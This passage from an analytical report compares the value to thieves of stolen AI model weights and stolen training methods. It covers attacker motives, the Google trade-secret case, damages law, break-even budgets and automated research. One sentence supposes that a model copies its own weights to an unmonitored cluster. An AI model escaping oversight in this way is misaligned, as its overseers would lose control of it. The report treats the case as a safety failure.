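| 4 years | About 1,300 times | 1.0 times | 1.6 times | 6 times |

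The gain peaks at a lag of about nine months if the usable share halves every six months, at 17 months if it halves every year, and at nearly three years if it halves every two years. Nobody has measured this rate for AI. Von Ehrlich warns that nearly all studies in the economic literature assume the shape of the relationship in advance, which makes them a poor guide to where a peak lies, and that warning applies here too.

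The gain from stolen methods seems most likely to peak for a rival about a year behind. Such a developer has trained broadly similar models with similar software, and its staff would recognise most of what they read. A developer whose knowledge stopped at the end of 2023 would never have trained a reasoning model. The best Chinese labs have models only months behind, so they are probably not far enough behind to gain the most, unless distillation is hiding a larger lag in their methods.

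With stolen weights, by contrast, the gain in capability keeps growing the further behind the thief is, provided it has the chips to run the model. This is because running a model takes about the same skill however far behind the thief is.

### Help from AI assistants

AI coding assistants probably make stolen recipes usable by less skilled developers. An assistant can explain unfamiliar code, rewrite it for a different chip and look for errors such as OpenLLaMA's faulty tokeniser. It does some of the work of a "gatekeeper", Cohen and Levinthal's term for a person who translates outside knowledge for colleagues.

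In April 2026, Epoch AI thought AI was speeding up frontier companies' own research noticeably but not dramatically, and expected the effect to grow. Understanding a working training method should be easier than inventing one, so AI assistants may already help a thief more than they help the leader. But they can't replace the chips needed to check whether a method works at scale, and their users still have to notice when an explanation is wrong.

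In the table, better assistants would make the usable share fall more slowly, so the gain would peak at a longer lag. Epoch AI notes that leading companies could limit this effect by keeping their best models to themselves. However, anyone can download an assistant that is only a few months behind. A thief who took both the recipe and the weights could also use the stolen model to help carry out the recipe.

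## Which attackers want weights, and which want secrets?

Weights appeal to a wider range of attackers than secrets do. Most attackers other than rival developers have no training cluster and nobody who could follow a training recipe, but they could run a stolen model. Secrets appeal mainly to large developers and the governments behind them, who are also the attackers most likely to change which company or country leads in AI.

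### States

A state with frontier developers, such as China, could use both. Its intelligence agencies could run a stolen model for hacking or for sorting through intercepted messages, and would gain most from a model they couldn't get any other way. Its developers would probably gain more from training methods, which the state could give to several companies at once. But each company would have to tell some of its engineers, which makes exposure more likely. Chinese developers also publish a lot of their research, so a stolen method might end up in a paper. The supply of chips limits what the state can do with either kind of theft.

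A state without frontier developers has much less use for a recipe. It could apply some post-training secrets to an open-weight model, or trade what it stole to a country with more chips. It could use stolen weights straight away, since eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have enough memory to run a trillion-weight model if each weight is compressed to one byte. The state could remove the safeguards and use the model for mass surveillance or weapons development, two of the motives Banerjee lists. Free Chinese models can already do some of this work, so here too a restricted model would be the most valuable thing to steal.

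Such a state probably couldn't make much money by selling public access to the stolen model. Banerjee gives the example of Russia, which has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. In a made-up example, producing a million tokens costs the developer $1 and the thief $2, because the thief has fewer and older chips. At a price of $1.50, the developer makes a profit and the thief loses 50 cents per million tokens. Avoiding the training cost doesn't help the thief compete, because the developer has already spent that money and can ignore it when setting prices.

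The thief might do better with a very good unreleased model. Banerjee expects the developer would then release its own best model and win the customers back, although bureaucracy might slow the developer down.

### Competing companies

A competing AI company usually has the chips and researchers to use stolen methods, and it can hide those methods inside its next training run. Weights are harder to hide. The company would have to keep an enormous file where its own staff might find it, and it could never openly sell access to the model. It could still test a stolen, unreleased model to learn what its competitor was about to release, or use the model to grade the answers of one it was training.

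The law is a bigger obstacle for a company than for a foreign intelligence agency. A court can seize a company's assets and send its executives to prison, and any employee who knows about a theft can report it. A company can also lawfully learn many of a competitor's methods by hiring the competitor's staff.

### Criminals, terrorists and activists

A criminal group could use stolen weights for fraud or hacking, but a free model or a stolen customer account is often good enough, and with a stolen account the group doesn't need its own chips to run the model. Extortion looks more profitable. A group can threaten to publish a developer's weights or methods even if it can't use them, and the developer already knows what they are worth. A group planning extortion may therefore not care which it steals.

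A terrorist group may need a model to work only once, so it would matter little if stolen weights soon went out of date. The group would want weights with a dangerous ability that free models lack. Most training secrets would be useless to it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and prompting methods are cheap to apply, so they could help even individuals get more out of a public model.

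Few terrorist groups could break into a leading lab. Banerjee thinks attackers with little skill might do so if hacking became much easier than defence, but considers states the greater danger even then. Terrorist groups are more likely to use a model that somebody else has leaked.

An activist might leak either the weights or the training recipe for ideological reasons. Published weights would be useful to anyone with enough chips to run them, while a published recipe would mainly help developers with training clusters. The recipe would reduce the leader's advantage over all its followers without putting any of them far ahead of the others. An employee who believed AI should be open could publish a few pages of notes on the recipe without ever having access to the weights. Banerjee doubts that a state would publish a stolen model, because the theft would then become a diplomatic problem.

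Banerjee also lists the possibility that a model copies its own weights to a cluster where nobody monitors it. That would be a serious safety failure, but it would help a rival developer only if the rival obtained the copy.

### Middlemen

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that an attacker who can't use a secret may be able to sell it to someone who can. But secrets are hard to sell. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that a buyer can't judge information without seeing it, and has no reason to pay after seeing it. A buyer of a training method might also need an expensive training run to test it.

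Stolen weights are easier to demonstrate to a buyer than stolen secrets, because the seller can let the buyer question the model without handing over the file. The buyer still has to trust that the seller will deliver the same model and won't sell it to others. Banerjee thinks another country might pay $100 million or more for stolen weights, but doubts they are worth that much when free models are only a couple of months behind.

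Brokers already resell hacking tools. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) concerns Operation Zero, a Russian company that advertises itself as a reseller of these tools, with the Russian government among its customers. The United States sanctioned the company in connection with eight tools that an insider had stolen from an American defence contractor. Buyers can test a hacking tool by running it, as they can with model weights, so this market is a better precedent for selling weights than training methods.

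The table summarises the comparison. The last column is a judgement based on what each attacker could do, since there is little direct evidence of what they want.

| Attacker | Use for weights | Use for secrets | Main obstacles | Likely preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with frontier developers | Hacking, intelligence work, training its own models | Better training at several companies | Chip supply, exposure | Secrets for its developers, restricted weights for its agencies |
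| State without them | Hacking, surveillance, weapons development | Improving free models, trading with other states | Few chips and researchers | Weights |
| Competing company | Testing unreleased models, grading answers | Better training | Legal risk | Secrets |
| Criminal group | Fraud, hacking, extortion | Extortion, resale | Cheaper alternatives to stolen weights | Whichever is easier to steal |
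| Terrorist group | A single attack | Getting more out of free models | Lack of skill and equipment | Restricted weights |
| Activist | Publication | Publication | Getting access | Weights, or documents if those are all an employee can reach |
| Middleman | Resale | Resale | Distrustful buyers, falling value | Weights |

### The Google case

The Google theft that Aschenbrenner cited in 2024 has since gone to trial. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to work on the software that runs its supercomputing data centres, and his job gave him access to confidential documents about them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he copied material from internal files into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to a personal account. He uploaded more than 1,000 files between May 2022 and May 2023 without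 Google noticing.

Weeks after the first upload, a Chinese start-up offered Ding a job as its chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which planned to develop software for managing large clusters of AI chips. That December, Google detected a new upload he had made from China. Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and didn't mention the earlier files. Google found them three weeks later, after learning he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

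The indictment lists seven categories of trade secrets, covering Google's own AI chips, the machines and software built around them, its systems for using another company's chips, and a custom network card. The categories don't include any model's weights or a training recipe in the usual sense. The documents explain how to build and run a supercomputer, not how to train a particular model on it.

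The prosecution and defence disagreed about how much these documents were worth. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecution experts thought the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years to build. The defence replied that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell them, and that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents at issue. According to the prosecutors, Ding uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for technical details, so he may have valued them partly as a way to raise money.

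On 29 January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions for lack of such evidence but upheld the trade secret convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

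MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Judge Chhabria's finding that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to have government ties. At most, he thought, Ding had come to want "to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes another passage, in which he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The case therefore reveals little about what the Chinese government wants to steal, although people often cite it as Chinese espionage.

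Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Both sides have appealed. The Justice Department wants the espionage convictions restored (ABC News, 2026, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*), and Ding is challenging his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

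In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three related companies. China's commerce ministry objected and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Departing staff

Other disputes are about people moving between American companies. In 2020 a federal judge sentenced Anthony Levandowski, a former Uber executive, to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google's self-driving car project. The judge called it the "biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the Department of Justice. President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021, before he began his sentence.

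In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI made similar accusations in two civil lawsuits. It first sued a former engineer, alleging that he had taken confidential files before a planned move to OpenAI. It then sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI was recruiting xAI's staff to obtain xAI's secrets.

Hiring a rival's employees is legal and can transfer much of the same knowledge as stealing its training methods. New hires mustn't bring files or reveal trade secrets, but they can use general skills and experience from the old job. The line between experience and trade secrets is often unclear. New hires can also explain why a method works and which alternatives failed, which a stolen document may not do. But their knowledge of the old employer's methods soon goes out of date, so a company would have to keep hiring to stay informed.

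An American lab that can hire from its competitors therefore has less to gain from stealing their methods. A Chinese lab has fewer opportunities to hire from American labs, so stealing their methods is worth more to it. Hiring doesn't give any lab a lawful copy of a competitor's weights.

### What known cases reveal

Neither criminal case involved stolen weights, but that is weak evidence that thieves prefer secrets, because insiders take what they can reach. Ding could copy documents through a notes app, but not terabytes of weights. If he had no practical way to take weights, he would have taken documents whichever he valued more. The documents also suited his plans, since Zhisuan was going to sell software for running clusters.

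Thefts by states rarely become public. Intelligence agencies try to hide their thefts, and the victim may never notice. A government that detects a theft may say nothing, to avoid revealing how it found out. Hackers working from abroad are also hard to bring to trial. Ding, by contrast, was still in the United States when the FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024, though he had booked a one-way flight to Beijing for the next day.

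Suppose foreign hackers steal weights 20 times and employees steal documents 20 times. If 5% of the hackers' thefts and 25% of the employees' thefts become public, the public record will contain one theft of weights and five of documents, even though both were equally common. These percentages are invented, but a difference of that size seems plausible.

Prosecutors can prove that someone copied files much more easily than they can prove what someone said in a conversation. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even attackers with few resources could get secrets through people, such as an employee who says too much at a conference. The public record therefore probably omits many stolen secrets, as well as any weights that states have stolen, and nobody knows which it omits more often.

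## What are weights and secrets worth in money?

Neither stolen weights nor stolen training methods have a public market price, but the techniques economists and courts use to value unsold knowledge give rough estimates for both. By these estimates, weights are usually worth more to a rival with a small training budget, and training methods are usually worth more to one that spends a billion dollars or more a year. The spending level at which methods become more valuable changes a lot if free models are nearly as good as the stolen one.

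### A stock of knowledge

Economists often treat a company's knowledge as a stock that grows with research and shrinks with age. If K(t) is the value of the stock in year t, R(t) is that year's research spending and δ is the depreciation rate, then

K(t) = (1 − δ)K(t−1) + R(t)

Suppose a company has a research stock worth $1 billion, δ is 20%, and it spends $300 million on research this year. The old stock shrinks to $800 million, and the new spending brings the total to $1.1 billion. If a company spends the same amount every year, its stock settles at R/δ. That is about seven years' spending when δ is 15% and four years' when it is 25%. The formula values research at what it cost, so a failed experiment adds as much to the stock as a breakthrough that cost the same.

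Knowledge, such as an AI secret, earns its owner less once others learn it or find something better. Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, estimated this rate of decline, δ, from patent renewals. In several European countries in the 1930s, owners had to pay a yearly fee to keep a patent in force, and the fee rose as the patent aged. A sensible owner would stop paying once the patent earned less than the fee.

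If income from a patent falls at a rate δ while the fee rises at a rate g, the fee rises relative to the income at a rate of g + δ. Owners should therefore drop patents faster in countries where fees rise faster. Fees rose by about 8.5% a year in the Netherlands and 14.3% in Switzerland, for example. Pakes and Schankerman used such differences to separate δ from g, and estimated δ at 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18% to 36%. Earlier researchers had assumed it was at most 10%.

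They checked this against a survey in which about 35 companies expected the results of product research to be "virtually obsolete" after nine years on average. If "virtually obsolete" means that income has fallen to a tenth of its starting level, the decay rate δ is 26%. Patents might still lose value more slowly than other knowledge, because the law protects them from copying.

Official statistics use similar depreciation rates. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assumed a rate of 15% for all business research in 2006 and introduced separate rates for each industry a year later. Li (2011) explains that BEA took the midpoints of published estimates and scaled them down towards 15%, so the rates differ less between industries than the published estimates did. For software, *Measuring Depreciation of Intangibles* (2024) estimated depreciation from the decline in online searches for individual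 programs. This method tracks the popularity of a finished product, so it is a better comparison for weights than for training methods.

The table compares these rates with figures for AI based on the earlier calculations.

| What loses value | Basis of the estimate | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patented inventions in the 1930s | Renewal fees | 25% |
| American business research in general | BEA's 2006 assumption | 15% |
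| Research on computers and electronics | BEA's 2007 rate | 16.5% |
| Software titles | Online searches | 13.4% to 19.4% |
| A stolen training recipe | Fall in the share of compute it saves | About 30% to 70% |
| The weights of an AI model | Fall in the cost of training an equal model | 67% to 94% |

A recipe that makes training 2.4 times as efficient saves about 58% of the compute at first. Under the earlier assumptions about how a thief's advantage fades, it would save only 20% to 41% a year later. The range for weights is based on the compute needed to train an equal model falling by a factor of 3 to 16 each year. It doesn't include the effect of free models, which could make the weights lose value faster.

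### Do AI secrets leak faster?

AI knowledge seems to lose value several times as fast as ordinary industrial knowledge, but perhaps not because it leaks faster. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, from a survey of 100 American companies, that rivals generally learned of a company's development decisions within 12 to 18 months and learned how a new product or process worked within about a year.

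Reasoning models took 14 months to become public knowledge, which is similar to industrial secrets in the 1980s, and AlphaFold 2 took only seven. AI secrets may therefore leak somewhat faster than industrial secrets did then, but the larger difference is probably how much AI methods improve in the meantime.

For a fast-growing company, the depreciation rate makes little difference to the size of its research stock. Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year. If a company's research spending grows that fast, its research stock is worth 1.27 times the current year's spending at a depreciation rate of 15%, and 1.08 times at 70%. At least 79% of the stock, valued at cost, therefore comes from the current year, and a thief who copied everything a year ago would have missed that share.

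The innovator's cost is also a poor measure of what a thief saves, because a rival can often imitate a product legally for less. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes a study of 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took 70% as long. The cost ratio varied widely, falling below 40% or above 90% for about half the products.

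Imitation cost at least as much as innovation for about one product in seven. In many of those cases, the innovator had practical experience that wasn't in its patents. That kind of knowledge makes a training recipe valuable, so theft should save a rival the most where legal imitation is most expensive.

### How courts value a stolen secret

American courts can price a stolen trade secret in three main ways. They can count the owner's loss, such as profits on customers who left, or the thief's gain, including the development costs it avoided. They can also set a reasonable royalty, the fee the two sides might have agreed for a licence. *Second Circuit Narrows Defend Trade Secrets Act Remedies* (Drab and Peschel, 2023) explains that under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner can recover both its own loss and the thief's gain if they don't overlap. A court can also issue an injunction,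 an order to stop using the secret.

Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, writes that both model weights and private training methods comfortably qualify as trade secrets. A court's award for either is harder to predict, because the measures of damages can produce very different amounts.

In one case, a jury awarded TriZetto $285 million for the development costs that Syntel had avoided by misusing TriZetto's secrets, which included source code, testing tools and 97 manuals. TriZetto made Facets, a program for the healthcare industry, and paid Syntel to provide services to its customers. In 2012 they changed their contract so that Syntel could compete for this work, but Syntel still had no right to use TriZetto's confidential material to do so.

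In May 2023 a federal appeals court upheld the finding of theft but cancelled that award. The court limited its conclusion about the award to "this specific case" (ruling attached to TriZetto's 2023 petition to the Supreme Court). The law firm Kramer Levin notes that the court still accepted avoided costs as a valid measure in principle.

According to IP Update's *No Lost Value Damages Despite Trade Secret Misappropriation*, the court found that TriZetto had lost only $8.5 million in profits, so the two measures of damages for the same theft differed 34-fold. The secrets had kept their value, Syntel had not built its own software from them, and a permanent injunction stopped it from using them again. A commentator for IPWatchdog (2023) criticised the decision, arguing that judges should overrule a jury only when no reasonable person could have agreed with it.

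### Pricing the two AI thefts

The same measures give very different prices for the hypothetical leader's weights and recipe. Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's final training run cost $500 million and that final runs took 9.6% of its research computing, as at OpenAI in 2024. Its research computing then cost about $5.2 billion in total, including $4.7 billion for experiments and other research. Suppose also that the rival has a tenth of that total, or $520 million a year, and that its methods are six months behind the leader's, though distillation hides the lag. The leader's recipe would then make the rival's training 2.4 times as efficient.

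| Measure | Stolen weights | Stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's loss | Profit from customers who switch to the stolen model | Profit from customers who switch to the rival's improved models |
| Owner's development costs | $500 million for the final run, or $5.2 billion with the research behind it | Up to $4.7 billion |
| Thief's own saving | Up to $500 million | About $300 million a year |
| Reasonable royalty | Probably below $500 million | Probably below $300 million a year |

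The owner's loss from either theft could be close to zero. A rival that uses stolen weights only to grade its own model's answers takes no customers directly. If a rival steals training methods and wins customers a year later, the owner has to show how much of that success came from the stolen methods rather than the rival's own work.

The leader's development costs have the opposite problem, because they can far exceed what the rival would have spent. A company with $520 million a year would not have spent $4.7 billion on research. Much of that money also went on failed ideas and synthetic data, which the thief may not have taken. Tishler nevertheless advises AI companies to keep records of what they invest in their models, since this will matter if they sue.

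A royalty can't sensibly exceed what the rival expects to gain. But the leader might refuse to license its best methods to a competitor at any price, in which case a court would be estimating the price of a deal that would not have happened.

The reasons for cancelling TriZetto's award might not apply to an AI theft. Unlike Syntel, a rival that trained a model with a stolen method would have used the secret to build its own product. An injunction could make an American company delete stolen weights, but it couldn't make the company's engineers forget a method. A Chinese developer with no American assets could ignore both the injunction and the damages, so these prices matter mainly in disputes between companies that an American court can reach.

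Damages for stolen weights may also depend on whether distillation is legal, which Tishler considers an open question. Studying a public product to learn how it works is normally lawful. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that mass copying could be improper even if each piece of information was public. The case concerned a program that collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website in four days. If courts allow distillation, a rival can lawfully and cheaply get part of a model's value, so stealing the weights saves it less.

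### The break-even budget

Comparing what each theft saves the rival gives a simple test. A recipe with a multiplier of 2.4 saves 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%, of the rival's yearly training budget, meaning the money it spends on computing for both experiments and final runs. If the weights save W and the recipe's full benefit lasts T years, the two thefts are worth the same when

budget = W / (0.58 × T)

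If W is $500 million and T is one year, the break-even budget is about $860 million. Only a rival that spends more than this gains more from the recipe than from the weights.

A good free model reduces W. Suppose the stolen model would be useful for a year, but the rival could download an equally good free model after four months. The rival would then get only a third of the benefit from the theft, or $167 million. If a free model is already nearly as good, the stolen weights might be worth only $50 million. The next table gives the break-even budget in each case. In the row for a fading benefit, the recipe loses value as in the earlier example with β = 0.48, and the budget stays constant.

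| How long the recipe helps | No free equivalent for a year | Free equivalent after four months | Free model already nearly as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | $1.7 billion | $570 million | $170 million |
| One year | $860 million | $290 million | $90 million |
| Two years, with a fading benefit | $700 million | $230 million | $70 million |
| Two years, with the full benefit | $430 million | $140 million | $40 million |

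The hypothetical rival spends $520 million. If nobody releases a free equivalent, the rival gains more from the weights unless the recipe keeps its full benefit for well over a year. If an equal model becomes free after four months, the rival gains more from the recipe in every case except the one where the recipe lasts six months. For this rival, the release of free models matters more than how long the recipe lasts, within the plausible range.

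MiniMax and Z.ai, with yearly research computing budgets of $141 million and $216 million, are closer to the point where the weights and the recipe are worth the same. If a free equivalent arrives after four months and the recipe's benefit fades over two years, both would gain more from the weights, though for Z.ai the difference is small. The calculation also overstates the recipe's value, because it assumes that better methods cut the cost of experiments as much as the cost of final training runs.

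But the calculation also overstates the value of weights when the rival is small. A company with $200 million a year to spend would not have paid for a $500 million run, so stealing the weights saves it at most a year's budget. A recipe that keeps its full benefit for two years saves 117% of a year's budget, so by this measure it would be worth more than weights to a rival of any size. The stolen model might still earn a small company more than the cost it avoided, because the company could sell a service that it could never have built.

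The break-even budget also depends on the price of the training run. Tishler cites a reported figure of more than $2 billion for developing GPT-5. If stolen weights saved a rival that much, the break-even budget for a recipe with a one-year benefit would be about $3.4 billion. But most of that cost was probably research rather than the final run, and a rival with its own research programme would not have to repeat all of it.

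### What AI companies pay for knowledge

AI companies' budgets are another clue to what methods are worth. OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai all spent several times as much on computing for other research as on final training runs. They presumably expected the research to repay its cost, since they could have spent the money on bigger final runs.

The finished model already includes the results of the research, so a stolen recipe isn't necessarily worth several times as much as stolen weights. But the research costs so much that Epoch AI considers it the main reason AI companies aren't yet profitable.

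Epoch AI also cites an economic study of what companies gain from each other's research without stealing it. When other companies working on similar technology increase their research by 10%, a company's market value rises by 2% to 3%. The study covers ordinary companies and small changes, so it can't be used to price a complete recipe, but it shows that investors value knowledge that leaks.

Researchers' pay is a less reliable guide to what secrets are worth. A junior researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic earns roughly $350,000 a year, so the $300 million that the recipe would save the rival could pay more than 850 of them for a year. Hiring 100 would cost $35 million a year and might bring a good deal of relevant experience.

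Researchers' pay is a poor measure of what their knowledge of training methods is worth. Each researcher knows only part of a recipe and can't legally bring an employer's secrets to a new job. Several people can usually offer the same knowledge, which keeps its price down. Companies also pay for future work, so even a very high salary is weak evidence of the price of what a researcher already knows. Epoch AI describes the pay of the very best researchers as exorbitant and notes that labs often recruit them from each other. The offers made to these researchers probably come closest to a market price for know-how, though they also reflect talent.

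### Harms without a price

All of these methods measure gains and losses to companies, so they leave out most of the reasons governments worry about theft. An army that used a stolen model to plan attacks might not take any customers from the developer, so a court could find that the developer had lost nothing, even if the theft changed the outcome of a war. Tishler notes that by April 2026 the White House was already treating the distillation of American models as a matter of national security.

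The developer also doesn't pay for most of the damage if criminals or terrorists misuse its model. Even a small chance of a disaster can outweigh everything a rival saves. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance a stolen restricted model leads to an attack that costs society $100 billion. The expected harm is $1 billion, twice the cost of the training run in the example.

This kind of harm adds more to the cost of losing weights than to the cost of losing a recipe, because a thief can misuse weights without training anything. The military harm from a stolen recipe would come more slowly, as a hostile country's developers built better models over several years, and would be much harder to trace to the theft.

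## Does the answer change when AI does the research?

If a stolen model can do AI research, a rival can use copies of it to develop better training methods. The theft then speeds up the rival's progress as well as giving it a better model. If the speed-up is large enough, stealing the weights would help the rival more than stealing the leader's training methods. Current models probably don't speed up research that much, and a rival with few chips would need a much bigger speed-up than a rival with many.

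### Copies as researchers

Anyone who holds a model's weights can run as many copies as their chips allow, day and night. The copies also need chips for experiments, because most ideas about training have to be tested.

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In mid-2027 of the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on running 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% on experiments. Its methods improve ten times as fast as they would without AI. A rival that stole the model's weights and had a tenth of OpenBrain's compute, divided the same way, could run 25,000 copies. That is many times the staff of a typical lab, but the rival could run only a tenth as many experiments as OpenBrain.

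Stolen training methods bring the rival's methods up to the leader's level once. If the rival instead steals the weights of a model that can do AI research, its methods get no immediate boost but improve faster. If the model doubles the rival's pace, then after six months the rival has made six months of extra progress, about as much as it would have gained from stealing methods six months ahead of its own.

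The copies might also rediscover some of the leader's secrets. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 do some of the post-training of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception. With only about 2,400 training examples, the resulting model scored close to the released one on those ten problems. Sonnet 5 may have found a different method from the one Anthropic's staff used, but that may not matter to a thief if the results are similar.

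Rediscovering a big invention would be harder. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had AI models design experiments for eight AI research tasks and used another model to check 540 of the final entries against the literature. Most entries tuned or combined known methods, and some changed an existing component. None contained a new component, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most efficient runs. But the human experts who tried the same tasks didn't invent anything either, so the tasks may have rewarded other things. A current model could plausibly rediscover a secret that combines published ideas well, but there is less reason to expect it to invent something as significant as the transformer.

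A model might also disclose secrets it learned from internal documents. Banerjee adds that it could also pick them up through online learning, in which a model keeps learning while people use it. A company that relied on AI models to do its research would have a good reason to teach them its methods, and the weights would then contain some of those methods.

### Aschenbrenner's worst case

Aschenbrenner wanted the strictest security for training secrets years before he wanted it for weights. But the theft he feared most was of an automated researcher's weights just before an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI models build better ones. In Situational Awareness, he argued that with those weights China could automate its own research, even if it had been far behind, and the American lead would vanish. He thought the United States would have time to work on safety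 if it led by a year or two, but not if it led by only a month or two.

Aschenbrenner wrote as if the weights would be enough, but a thief would also need the chips to run many copies and test the ideas they produce. He did expect that China might eventually build more data centres than the United States, which would solve this problem. That hasn't happened so far, as the small capacity of Huawei's data centre in Horinger suggests.

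### The theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* works through such a theft in more detail. In its scenario, the worst that could happen in early 2025 is that secrets leak. By early 2026, a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's research 50% faster, and China could get nearly the same speed-up by stealing it. Chinese spies already take secrets all the time, but weights are harder to steal. China's leaders suspect they will get only one chance, since OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security, so they have to choose between stealing Agent-1 now and waiting for a better model.

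China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's research. Dean (2025) explains in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, that the theft matters so much by then because China is about six months behind and a lead in research speed can compound. The developer with faster research also builds the next AI researcher sooner.

The theft helps China a lot, but by August it is still two months behind. AI makes China's research 10 times as fast as it would otherwise be and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast, so each month OpenBrain's lead grows by an amount of progress that would take about 15 months without AI. AI 2027 attributes China's slower pace mainly to a shortage of compute, even though China has half as much as OpenBrain. The hypothetical rival, with a tenth of the leader's compute, would be in a much worse position.

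OpenBrain also has a better model, Agent-3, within about a month of the theft. Agent-3 speeds up OpenBrain's research but doesn't slow China's, since China can keep using Agent-2 until it has something better.

The scenario is one detailed guess, and its authors' median forecasts for advanced AI were later than 2027 even when they published it. Some of them later reused the plot in AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which a Chinese company more than six months behind again steals Agent-2. This time OpenBrain is only about a month ahead of its American competitors in AI research, so the thief gets a model that several companies will soon match, though this doesn't hurt the thief if those companies keep their models private.

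### A tenth of the copies

Banerjee gives the example of a private model that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast, and assumes that a thief would get the same speed-up. But a rival with a tenth of the compute would get a much smaller one.

Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute, shows how much less a rival gains if it runs fewer copies. Suppose a model makes the leader's research five times as fast without any more experiments. The leader's total labour must then be 5 to the power 1/0.55, or nearly 19 times its human staff, with AI accounting for almost 18. A rival that runs a tenth of the copies adds labour equal to about 1.8 times the leader's staff. If its own staff is as large as the leader's, its labour rises to 2.8 times what it was, and its research becomes only 1.75 times as fast.

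The next table repeats this for other speeds, using illustrative figures. The last column shows how long the rival would have to use the stolen model to gain as much as it would from a recipe six months ahead of its own. If the rival's methods would otherwise improve at the ordinary pace, a speed-up of *s* adds *s* − 1 months of progress every month, so it needs 6/(*s* − 1) months.

| Leader's speed with the model | Rival's speed with a tenth of the copies | Time needed to match the recipe |
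|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.06 times | More than 8 years |
| 2 times | 1.13 times | Nearly 4 years |
| 3 times | 1.3 times | 19 months |
| 5 times | 1.75 times | 8 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 3 months |
| 25 times | 7 times | 1 month |

The stolen copies would do more work than the rival's own staff once the model made the leader about 3.7 times as fast. That threshold would be lower for a rival with fewer people. Dean estimated that in 2024 about 200 people at the leading Chinese company had access to its main secrets, compared with 1,000 at the leading American one. If the rival had a fifth of the leader's staff, the copies would do more work than its employees once the model made the leader 1.8 times as fast. A model that made the leader ten times as fast would make this rival nearly seven times as fast.

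The table may overstate the benefit of stealing the model. It assumes that the rival has spare chips to run the copies. If the rival had to take 20% of its chips away from experiments, its research would slow by about 10% before the copies contributed anything. The table also compares the stolen model with having no AI help, when the rival could have downloaded a free model.

A shortage of experiments might also matter more than the formula implies. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain at one point has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each working at 30 times human speed, but its methods improve only four times as fast. If that's realistic, most of the AI copies add very little, and running fewer of them would set a thief back far less than running fewer experiments.

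Even now, AI labour is cheap compared with experiments. The agents that Chen and colleagues used cost about $4 an hour, so six per cent of the rival's $520 million research budget would buy 7.8 million hours a year, or about 890 agents running continuously. But the rival could run agents based on free models just as cheaply, so it would gain from the theft only if the stolen model did better research.

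### How much research AI does now

Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. But Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The gap suggests that writing code was never the main thing holding research back.

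If AI made the leader's research almost twice as fast, a rival with an equally large staff that ran a tenth as many copies of the stolen model would speed up its own research by at most 13%. Over four months, roughly the time until it could download an equal model, the rival would gain about half a month of progress. The recipe would give it six months. So for research alone, the recipe is worth far more than the weights at present.

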